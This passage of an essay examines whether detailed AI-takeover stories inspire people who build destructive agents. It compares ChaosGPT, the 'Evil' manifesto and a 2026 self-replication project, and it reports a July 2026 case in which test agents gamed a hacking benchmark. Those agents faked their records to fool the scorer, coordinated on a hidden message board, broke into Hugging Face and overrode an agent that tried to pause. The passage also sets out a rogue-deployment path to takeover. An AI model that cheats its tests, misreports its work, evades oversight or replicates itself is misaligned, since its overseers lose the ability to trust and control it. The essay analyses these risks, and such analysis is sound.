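The orders in these cases were much narrower than ChaosGPT's. Security staff routinely test logins and look for weak points, so a model can't always tell whether a request to do so is criminal. An order to destroy humanity has no legitimate use, and a well-guarded hosted model in late 2026 would probably refuse it from a prankster. That is a guess based on how such models usually behave, and the criminal cases don't test it.

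Someone building a destructive agent on an open-weight model doesn't need prompts that get around its refusals, because they can alter the model until it stops refusing. These models used to be too weak for that to matter much, but this is less true now. Security researchers at CleverHans found that even small ones can drive a computer worm.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models, including one it never meant to release, could hack. The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to use that flaw to retrieve hidden data, called the "flag". According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had relaxed its usual safeguards for the test. It relied on sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other.

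Many of the tasks had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898, and training had made them very reluctant to give up. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an AI research group, was one of three outside investigators whom OpenAI let into its records. She says in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ajeya Cotra* that the stuck agents, while looking for ways to cheat, found they could leave notes for each other on a server that supplied their sandboxes with software. About 1,200 agents used this improvised message board, and the same server gave them a way onto the internet.

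Within four hours they had a trick for working out the flag in any task, which would have earned them full marks. But some agents had read the ExploitGym paper online and warned in their messages that the scoring program would also check how they had got the flag. Hundreds of agents spent the next five days working on ways to fool this check, which OpenAI's version didn't have.

This led some of them to Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's AI models and datasets. From 10 July they used logins that its customers had left exposed online, and previously unknown flaws, to run commands on dozens of its servers. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, puts the number of agents at 700. Most were looking for information about the exam's scoring program, although early accounts said they were looking for the answers, and Cotra had assumed the same.

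Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, by which time agents had also gained full control of one of its research clusters. The company had missed earlier chances. The server had crashed on 4 July under the agents' traffic, and the staff who rebuilt it erased the message board without realising what it was. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* says they didn't know it existed. According to OpenAI, another of its teams had seen agents using the board in late May, but the people handling the crash hadn't grasped what that meant. The agents had a new board within days of the erasure.

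OpenAI had told the agents to hack a practice target, and its report refers to "dangerous actions that no human directed". One agent wrote that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Because nobody had ordered the attack, it falls outside the group of projects that began with ChaosGPT.

Similar cases came to light that summer. According to Furze, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its test runs and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations. In UK AISI's hacking exercise, agents went after real targets in 10 of 122 runs. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in those runs, 17 of them by a single model, Anthropic's Mythos 5. Anthropic's total presumably includes many runs in which an agent had no way out and no reason to look for one, so the difference in rates mostly reflects the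 task and the setup.

### "Skynet Day"

Kellman and Bahr (2026) report in *James Cameron tried to warn us* that "Skynet Day" became shorthand for 22 July, the day after OpenAI admitted that the agents were its own. They say the name came from the software learning and acting in ways its makers hadn't expected, which they compare to the moment in *Jurassic Park* when the velociraptors work out how to open a door.

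That's a fair description of an escape, but it is misleading about the motive, because Skynet attacks humanity to save itself and these agents were trying to pass a test. Kellman and Bahr concede that a Skynet like the one in the films is not imminent. The Oxford engineer Philip Torr made a better comparison, to the genie in *Aladdin*, who grants wishes exactly as people word them. "The model wasn't malicious", he said in Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*.

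Others thought even "rogue" was too strong a word. Furze quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who objected to a viral essay that described the agents as forming civilisations, growing giddy with excitement and dying. Seth argued that such language distracts people from the poor security that let the agents out. The critic Gary Marcus called the case "a study in arrogance and incompetence". They have a point, since Hugging Face's own investigation found familiar weaknesses, such as overly broad access and logins that stayed valid for too long, and OpenAI had more than one warning.

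But none of this makes the agents less capable. They still got in, even if weak security made it easier, and plenty of organisations are less secure than Hugging Face.

### What a malicious user could do with such agents

OpenAI's agents in July did not face most of the limits that had held ChaosGPT back. ChaosGPT's one helper had refused to cooperate, whereas hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined projects that other agents had started, and some risked failing their own task to test an idea for the rest. The message board let agents continue the work of others whose runs had ended. The agents also tried many routes, and Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 separate actions, most of which made no progress.

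The agents got in each other's way, and one complained on the board that others were ignoring its requests to pause. They also had an unreleased model, an enormous allowance of computing time and a backer paying for all of it, advantages that no prankster has. OpenAI expects other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon.

Hacking also suits agents unusually well because they learn almost immediately whether something has worked. An agent told to destroy humanity would get no such feedback. It could break into a laboratory's computers and still be far from causing a pandemic, for the same reasons Aum Shinrikyo failed. The damage at Hugging Face was also modest. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the company found no sign of tampering with its public models or datasets.

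So if a model accepted an order like ChaosGPT's now, it would probably do more than post two tweets. Theft, blackmail or the disruption of a badly protected service would be plausible, but on this evidence extinction would not. Axios reports that Michael Dalton, a researcher at OpenAI, expects attackers to "intentionally deploy, optimize, weaponize, and use offensive agent collectives" in the near future. The Taiwan operation suggests that someone had already begun doing this on a small scale before OpenAI knew about its own.

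### Cotra's warning

Cotra went further than Dalton, writing in late August, after the investigators published their report, that the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was comparing it with the reward hacks of six months earlier, in which agents scored well without doing the task. Typically, a single agent had peeked at an answer file.

On 30 August she expanded the passage to explain what might happen next. Another jump of the same size in the agents' scale, cooperation, ambition and deceit might lead them to set up a "rogue deployment", meaning copies that keep running inside an AI company without its knowledge. She thinks the best agents will probably be able to do this within six months. They could then recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to catch them. As the company handed over more of its work, they could come to control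 how it builds AI. By then governments and armies might depend on that AI, and the agents could seize power by force.

She forecasts only the first step and considers the chain of events after it plausible. Some readers mistakenly thought she was predicting a takeover in six months.

The figure "more than 50%" is hard to interpret because it describes a share of a distance whose end is unknown, not a probability. Cotra is honest that it only "feels like" that. Her reasons are more useful than the number. At least 96 of the transcripts she and her colleagues studied, about 7 per cent, contained a false record of what the agent had done. The agents faked these records to fool the scoring program, but people read the same transcripts. A separate, earlier METR study from 2026, quoted in 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, also found that agents "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest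 tasks.

The later steps need a company that keeps handing over control and fails to notice for a long time. But the July agents crashed a server and set off an alarm at OpenAI, and their victim went public within a week. Cotra replies that they were barely trying to hide from people and easily could have. She may be right that they could have tried harder, but the incident doesn't show whether they would have succeeded.

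Her scenario has no malicious user, and it takes place inside an AI company, where the agents have the newest models and vast amounts of computing power. A stranger with a laptop could give an agent the same aim but would not have those models or that much computing power.

### A project that quotes the warning

By 3 September somebody had published a small open-source project inspired by the warning. Its public page describes the Hugging Face attack, quotes Cotra and mentions that others dismissed the affair as marketing. The page also includes the question of whether this could really lead to the destruction of humanity, with the answer "There's only one way to find out!" The project instructs agents to live and multiply without human supervision. It had one star, which works as a user's bookmark, on the code-sharing site GitHub, and nobody has documented any effect.

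The words in quotation marks are Cotra's own, but the page omits "feels like" and the comparison with earlier cheating, so it presents her hedged impression as a definite judgment. It fairly represents her other point, that she wasn't sure there would be such a clear warning again before it was too late.

The project mentions destruction only in its pitch to human readers. The agents' stated aim is to increase the number and welfare of AIs that live free of human control, which the page presents as a matter of rights. The project still counts as deliberately destructive in the broad sense, because its purpose is escape from human control. It also fits one of the motives that Hendrycks and colleagues expected, the conviction that AIs deserve freedom, better than ChaosGPT did. Its maker may not hold that conviction, since the line about finding out reads like a joke and the rest could have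 been written in the same spirit.

The idea of AIs that spread by themselves was circulating well before September. In 2024, METR published a threat model called "rogue replication". It clearly overlaps in theme with the project, though METR was describing a danger and the project is an invitation to bring one about. *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes hypothetical agents that pay their own running costs by freelancing or selling software. Its author calls the stories parables and is "mostly trying to communicate a vibe".

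A much more popular project had a similar aim, but its summary doesn't mention takeover or the end of the world. SourcePulse, a directory of open-source software, lists it as a program for "sovereign" agents that earn money, copy themselves and evolve without human help. The program had 4,524 stars, so thousands of programmers were at least curious about self-sustaining agents. We can't tell from the stars how many people ran it or whether any of its agents earned enough to keep operating.

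Some of this activity may be empty talk. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a 2026 post on the subject, judges that a service that would host such agents beyond any person's control is probably a cryptocurrency scam. The post considers it plausible that a similar service that works could appear within about a year. It also distinguishes an agent that copies its model from one that copies only its "personality". Model files are huge, and companies like OpenAI guard theirs. A persona file and some notes take up almost no space, and the copy can keep using the same hosted model as the original.

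AI agents can copy a whole model under favourable conditions. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports on a Palisade Research test in which agents hacked into other machines, copied their model files across and started working replicas. The researchers had planted the weaknesses for the agents to find. A security expert quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* pointed out that malware has copied itself between computers for decades, and that the use of a language model was new.

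An agent that copies only its personality depends on somebody else's model. If the provider closes the account, every copy that relies on it stops. An agent with its own open-weight model doesn't have this problem, but it needs a powerful computer and some way to pay for it.

### What companies and governments did

OpenAI locked away the model that had driven the attack, delayed some training runs and built more isolated sandboxes. It also used much more computing power to monitor the reasoning that agents write out as they work. Axios reports that the company was "consciously slowing down research", including work on its next model, Astra.

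According to Platformer, no US law required OpenAI to publish as much detail about the incident as it did, and Torr suspected that other companies might not have been so forthcoming. However, Australia's prime minister criticised OpenAI for responding slowly after one of its agents targeted a government website, according to Jones (2026), in *Rogue OpenAI agent targeted Australian government site*.

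In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the Hugging Face attack. Their bill would require large developers to have the technical means to throttle their systems. That is a sensible response to what happened at OpenAI, where agents ran for days on the company's own computers. It would also help with a destructive agent that uses a large developer's hosted model, if the developer notices the agent. It wouldn't stop an agent that uses a model downloaded to someone's own computer, because the developer can't throttle that copy.

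## What detailed takeover stories add to films and novels

The open-source project of September 2026 quotes Ajeya Cotra, so its maker had evidently come across research on AI takeover. Neither ChaosGPT's maker nor whoever wrote Evil's manifesto cited anyone, so we can only compare the contents of ChaosGPT and the manifesto with stories that existed at the time.

The table divides each project into five elements that a maker could take from a story. "Could supply" means that the model would plausibly write the element itself if given little more than a hostile role.

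| Project | Element | What the project contained | In popular culture? | Could the model supply it? | Only in researched accounts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosGPT | Goal | Destroy and rule humanity, live forever | Yes | Yes | No |
| ChaosGPT | Role | A destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI | Yes | Yes | No |
| ChaosGPT | Motive | Humans threaten the AI and the planet | Yes | Yes | No |
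| ChaosGPT | Plan | Look up weapons, seek power, win followers | Partly | Yes, and it did | No |
| ChaosGPT | Know-how | None | – | – | – |
| Evil | Goal | Delete humanity | Yes | Yes | No |
| Evil | Role | AIs as "the new gods" | Yes | Yes | No |
| Evil | Motive | Revenge for slavery, disgust with humans | Yes | Yes | No |
| Evil | Plan and know-how | None | – | – | – |
| September 2026 | Goal | More AIs living free of human control | Partly | Yes | No, but the closest match is there |
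| September 2026 | Role | An independent rogue agent | Yes | Yes | No, but the page uses a researchers' term |
| September 2026 | Motive | AIs have a right to exist | Yes | Yes | No |
| September 2026 | Plan | Find somewhere to run, earn money, multiply | Partly | Probably | No, but a close match is there |
| September 2026 | Know-how | Agent software and general advice | No | Partly | No |

Everything in the table also appears outside researched accounts. Parts of the September project are almost exceptions, and they are the best reason to think that such accounts add anything.

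### Two warnings from 2022

By April 2023 anyone could read at least two detailed accounts of a takeover online. In Gwern's *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, a short story with a bibliography of real research, a training run goes wrong overnight. The AI reads an old web page about Clippy, an evil AI that makes paperclips. It plays the part of Clippy to predict the text better, and notices that Clippy's history matches its own. It then works out that it could get far more reward than it has ever earned by seizing the computers that calculate its score.

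The AI in the story breaks out through a badly written website, steals cryptocurrency, buys computing power and spreads to about a billion devices. Its copies stir up quarrels on social media and discredit the researchers investigating it. Within a month, the world's remaining nuclear missiles launch.

Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* has no characters and very little plot. Karnofsky assumes that AIs have for some reason joined forces to overthrow humanity, and asks whether they could succeed. His argument is mostly about numbers. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. Those copies would equal 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.

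In his scenario, the AIs mostly behave themselves while people give them more and more work. To win, they need a headquarters where nobody can switch off their servers. They might get one by making money, faking evidence that they are busy with ordinary work, or persuading people to rent property for them.

### Where ChaosGPT resembles them

Neither account has a villain in the usual sense. Gwern's AI pursues a high score and doesn't care about people, and Karnofsky leaves the AIs' motives for later essays. By contrast, ChaosGPT's maker told the AI to cause destruction partly for the AI's own amusement.

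The other motives are just as familiar from films. IFLScience's *An AI Program Is Currently Trying To Destroy Humanity* lists the view that humans threaten the agent's survival among the goals it "was given". Skynet attacks humans for roughly the same reason. The harm humans do to the planet comes up in *The Matrix* (1999), where a computer program tells its prisoner that humans are a disease. Even the more technical-sounding instruction to replicate has a precedent in one of the film's sequels, where the same program repeatedly copies itself.

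ChaosGPT's steps also don't follow the order of a researched story. Gwern's AI starts with money and computers, and the missiles come at the end. ChaosGPT started with the bomb and, according to The Decoder, only then concluded that it needed more power to get one.

That conclusion resembles a central idea in the research, that power helps with almost any goal. But the maker's second goal had already told the agent to accumulate power and resources, and a model could reach the same conclusion with less prompting. *Disturbing chat with ChatGPT* (2023), which ChatGPT Is Eating the World published six days before the video, reports what happened when someone asked ChatGPT to assume that it didn't care about human values. ChatGPT wrote that it might first "seek to acquire more resources and power", and that this might involve manipulating humans. It also considered extending its control over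 the internet and the financial system. Somebody else had shared the prompt online, so people were already passing such experiments around.

Karnofsky suggests that AIs might recruit human allies by sincerely promising that the AIs will probably end up in charge and "we'll treat you better when we do". ChaosGPT made a similar promise to a friendly Twitter user, according to VICE's *AI Tasked With ‘Destroying Humanity’ Now ‘Working on Control Over Humanity’*: "You and other supporters will be rewarded under our rule."

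The match with Karnofsky's essay is not strong evidence of borrowing, because tyrants in fiction and real life have long promised rewards to collaborators. ChaosGPT's maker had also asked for an AI that wins followers by manipulation.

ChaosGPT most obviously lacks patience. Karnofsky's AIs wait for an opportunity to act together. Gwern's AI considers lying low for years, which would improve its chances if nobody had noticed its escape, but decides this is too risky with only one copy of itself, so it moves fast while still trying to stay hidden.

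VICE quotes ChaosGPT's model calling Twitter an excellent place to manipulate people "while attempting to conceal my true intentions". The model then tweeted that the masses are easily swayed, with the hashtags #Domination and #Control.

This suggests that if the maker knew Gwern's or Karnofsky's accounts, very little of them got into the project. The lack of secrecy isn't evidence that the maker hadn't read them, because filming the agent for YouTube already ruled secrecy out.

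### The remark about the authorities

In "Hidden Message", the model wrote that human authorities might try to shut it down. This looks like the best candidate for an idea borrowed from Gwern's and Karnofsky's accounts, because fear of a shutdown is important in both: it is why Gwern's AI hurries and why Karnofsky's AIs need a headquarters.

If the video shows real output, the model wrote the remark, not the maker. Auto-GPT required self-criticism in every reply, and the maker had already told the model that humans threatened its survival and that it must continue to exist. With those instructions, a model criticizing a plan to manipulate the public could easily mention the authorities without drawing on a takeover story. The idea had also appeared in films long before. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL 9000 turns on its crew after learning that two of them may disconnect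 it.

The model probably hadn't learned the idea from Gwern or Karnofsky either. OpenAI said at the time that the training data for its models mostly ended in September 2021, before either of them had published the idea. The model could have learned something similar from older work, such as Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which Karnofsky draws on.

### Evil's manifesto

Evil's manifesto is even closer to films and plays. Its complaint that humans have used AIs as slaves is older than electronic computers. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which gave English the word "robot", factory-made workers revolt and wipe out humanity. The article headed "The Human Plague" closely matches the speech about disease in *The Matrix*, though "plague" is such an obvious insult that the author could easily have thought of it without the film.

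Tech Brew judged that any version of Moltbook would probably include a manifesto like this because of "our love of apocalyptic sci-fi stories". Models can produce this kind of drama without much encouragement. Platformer describes an earlier experiment by the pseudonymous researcher janus, in which bots talked with people and with each other. At one point the bots tried to stage a revolution, then backed out and tried to cover up the evidence.

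A researched account of an AI takeover would have been a poor source for the manifesto by Evil's author, whether human or machine, because an AI that kills everyone as a side effect of maximising its score has no grievance to express.

### What the September 2026 project drew on

The September project left much better clues. Early reports, including the New York Times article that The Star reprinted in August, said that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to their test. The correction came only on 26 August, when the outside investigators' account said the agents were after information about the scoring program. That account runs to more than 90 pages, according to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026).

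The project's public page has the corrected version. It was online by 3 September, so the maker had read the investigators' account, or something based on it, within about eight days. Such an odd, specific detail helps distinguish a real source from a vague resemblance.

The page also uses the term "rogue deployments", which researchers and people who follow their work already used. The podcaster Robert Wiblin, for example, used it in May 2026 when describing models that grab extra computing power to finish a task. Cotra's rogue deployments run inside an AI company, but the maker borrowed the term for agents that are supposed to run outside one and pay for themselves.

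The plan is harder to trace. It requires agents to find somewhere to run without supervision, cover their own costs and multiply, so that the rest survive if one is lost. METR's threat model of rogue replication closely matches this. Longterm Wiki summarises it as agents that acquire resources, evade shutdown and might grow to the equivalent of millions of people. PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources* adds that the authorities probably couldn't shut down a stealthy network of them.

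But the page doesn't mention this work, and there are other possible sources. The LessWrong parables about agents that support themselves by freelancing are at least as close. The cryptocurrency business had also been selling autonomous agents for two years, so someone who followed crypto news could have thought of the plan without ever hearing of METR. *Ode to Tunnel Vision* traces the trend to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that began managing its own Twitter account and crypto wallet in June 2024 and became a millionaire. By that December, the total market value of such agents was $10 billion.

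The page's stated motive is that AIs have a "complete right to exist and flourish". Karnofsky's essay raises this as an objection: "They have rights too". He replies that perhaps they should have rights, but that if AIs defeated us, he would expect them to run the world for goals that might have nothing to do with what people value. A reader could take the objection and ignore the reply. They could also have met the idea of AI rights in the 1989 episode of *Star Trek: The Next Generation* in which a hearing decides whether an android is property.

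The documented source is therefore research on a real event, along with one researcher's opinion of how serious it was. The plan may have come from threat research. There is no sign that the maker used a fictional story.

### Why detail might matter

Many people find the idea of a war between AI and humans comical, and Karnofsky wrote his essay to make it "feel more serious and real", as a good warning should. But if the essay makes the idea feel real to worried readers, it should also do so for the rare reader who likes the idea and had assumed it belonged only in films.

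Karnofsky's argument also doesn't depend on why the AIs attack. He asks what they could do if they were "for whatever reason" set on defeating humanity, and one possible reason is that a person told them to.

A detailed story can also give an agent a more practical order of steps. When ChaosGPT's maker asked it to destroy humanity, it looked up the largest bomb ever tested and then had no way to proceed. The AIs in Karnofsky's scenario spend much of their time on dull work such as earning money and securing servers. An agent can at least start on such work. The September project gives its agents little else to do, and its instructions to them don't mention weapons.

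Warnings can also draw attention to the dangers they describe. Cotra wrote that the world might not get such a clear warning again, and within days somebody was using her words to advertise a project of the kind she feared. Al-Zawahiri described much the same thing happening with warnings about biological weapons. Cotra also wrote that the incident felt more than halfway to a takeover, which may make escape look closer than it is. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026), an October guide for general readers, still classes a full escape as hypothetical, though perhaps not far off.

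The September project is good evidence that a warning can reach an imitator, but much weaker evidence that it changed what the imitator built. The quotation from Cotra is in the pitch to human readers. The instructions to the agents mention neither her nor the Hugging Face attack, so deleting the pitch would not change their orders. The more popular program for self-copying agents also had thousands of stars, and its summary didn't mention takeover. Cotra's warning may have only prompted the project and helped advertise it.

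A warning can still matter if it prompted someone to build a project they wouldn't otherwise have built, even if it didn't contribute any instructions. But nobody outside this project knows whether its maker would have built it anyway.

### Why it might add nothing

Films and novels already supply most goals and roles, and popular culture keeps absorbing what used to be specialist ideas. In *Poisonous Behavior*, Shroder (2026) describes the 2023 television comedy *Mrs. Davis*, in which nearly everyone on the planet obeys an AI. The AI began as a customer-service app that its creator pitched to a chicken-wing restaurant chain, with an instruction to achieve 100 per cent customer satisfaction. The show thus brought a version of the paperclip problem, in which an AI takes a harmless-sounding goal to extremes, to television in the same year that ChaosGPT appeared.

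News coverage also spreads these ideas. Once the New York Times has printed one, such as Nate Soares's worry about AIs enlisting human helpers, someone building a destructive agent can pick it up without reading the research. Detailed accounts therefore add less to what people already get from popular culture as their ideas reach the public.

These stories also contain very little know-how. On the Alignment Forum, where Gwern first posted the story, one reader took its many technical references seriously but couldn't work out how they fitted together. The story's crucial event is a stroke of luck, which nobody can copy. The AI makes "a subtly better choice than usual", and Gwern lists several things that choice might have been. Karnofsky's numbers wouldn't help a lone imitator either, because they depend on controlling the computing power that trained the first human-level AI.

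A maker who wants a takeover plan can ask a model for one. Windows Central's *ChatGPT lays out master plan to take over the world* reports a plan that starts with "I start by making myself too helpful to live without". This plan involves patience and concealment from the first step, features that Karnofsky's scenario has and ChaosGPT lacked. Because a model can supply these features, finding them in a project today would tell us little about what its maker had read.

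The model may have learned them from researched accounts. Gwern's story is about this danger. Its fictional company removes politically sensitive text from the training data but doesn't think to remove stories about paperclips, and one of those stories gives the AI its role. Anything learned this way counts as supplied by the model, but a writer deciding whether to publish should still consider the influence.

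The stronger case is clearly that detailed stories added nothing to ChaosGPT or Evil, because everything in both projects has a simpler explanation. The maker of the September project names one source, but its only visible contribution is to the project's pitch.

### Writers who worried about giving people ideas

Some people who write about AI takeover have considered the risk of imitators. *What about an AI that's SUPPOSED to kill us* acknowledges that somebody might misuse a list of murderous goals and gives the "potential solution" as "none". It does, however, limit itself to what might lead an AI to plan killings and leaves out specific plans for killing anyone.

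This is a sensible limit if the danger lies in know-how. Hendrycks and colleagues set a similar one when they kept their story about a virus vague. But the September project took a quotation from Cotra, not know-how. To avoid supplying it, she would have had to leave out her opinion of how serious the incident was, which would have defeated the purpose of a warning.

One reader who recommended Gwern's story on the Alignment Forum wrote, "I hope that all stories even at all vaguely like this one remain fiction." The remark leaves open whether publishing the story makes such events more or less likely.

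Another reader seems to have taken the story as a reason for caution. *Liberation Clippy*, a post on LessWrong, includes prompts that make language models act as Clippy, with a strong ideological slant. A commenter wondered whether this was a bad idea and asked, "Wasn't there a gwern story about not doing this?" This is a documented case of a detailed story making somebody more reluctant to see an AI play a villain, although it is one person's half-remembered impression and the prompts were already public. Films might have the same effect, though *The Terminator* doesn't suggest that the danger starts with giving a machine the wrong character to play.

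### From agents to stories

Real agents have also influenced takeover stories. In 2023, participants in AI Safety Camp, a programme for people who want to work on AI risk, wrote a story about a network of open-source agents that gets out of control. In the story, Auto-GPT helps start a craze for such agents, and a small group builds one that improves itself in order to score well on tests. The agent treats a safeguard that stops it from copying itself as a bug and gets round it. The copies spread, compete for computers and eventually control most of the world's technology.

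The writers say they developed the story at the camp to raise awareness, not to predict anything. They don't mention ChaosGPT, and nobody in the story orders an agent to destroy anything. The story draws on the excitement about Auto-GPT, but there is no evidence that ChaosGPT inspired it.

*What about an AI that's SUPPOSED to kill us* mentions ChaosGPT in its full title, which promises something that is "not ChaosGPT". It credits its idea to thinking about large-scale goals, Frankenstein's monster and a John Steinbeck character who kills without meaning to. ChaosGPT had evidently become a name that readers would recognise, which is a smaller influence than supplying a plot.

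When their agent escapes, the characters in the camp story publish only fragments of its code because they fear that somebody would run the whole thing on purpose. The story also leaves out some technical details, but its writers say they did this to make it easier to read.

One commenter on the story thought most of this plot was unnecessary, because somebody could just tell an AI to make as many copies of itself as possible, and probably would soon after it became feasible. The September 2026 project gives its agents almost that goal. Nothing suggests that its maker had seen the comment, and two people could have had such a simple idea independently.

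### What resemblance can't settle

A shared feature is evidence of borrowing only if people who hadn't read the story would be much less likely to produce it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one maker in ten has read a detailed takeover story. If 90 per cent of those readers and 80 per cent of other makers would build an agent that fears being shut down, then finding that fear in a project raises the chance that its maker had read such a story from 10 per cent to only 11 per cent. If 30 per cent of readers but only 1 per cent of other makers would include some more specific detail, finding that detail raises the chance to 77 per cent.

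ChaosGPT's remark about the authorities is like the fear of shutdown in this example. The September page's corrected account of the Hugging Face attack is more like the rarer detail, though it points to the investigators' report.

The three projects are also unlikely to be a representative sample. Journalists noticed ChaosGPT and Evil because they sounded like films, and an agent with a quieter, more researched plan would have made a duller headline. The September project had one star and would be easy to miss. Anyone who searches for makers influenced by researchers is most likely to find one who quotes them. The known cases could therefore lead us to overestimate the importance of popular culture among all such projects, or of research among the obscure ones.

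The people who matter most are probably missing from the public record. Someone who sincerely wanted an agent to take over, and who had learned from Karnofsky's essay that the AIs should behave well until they were ready, would have good reason not to publish a manifesto, a video or a call for volunteers. Someone who was scared out of trying by the same essay would also leave no trace.
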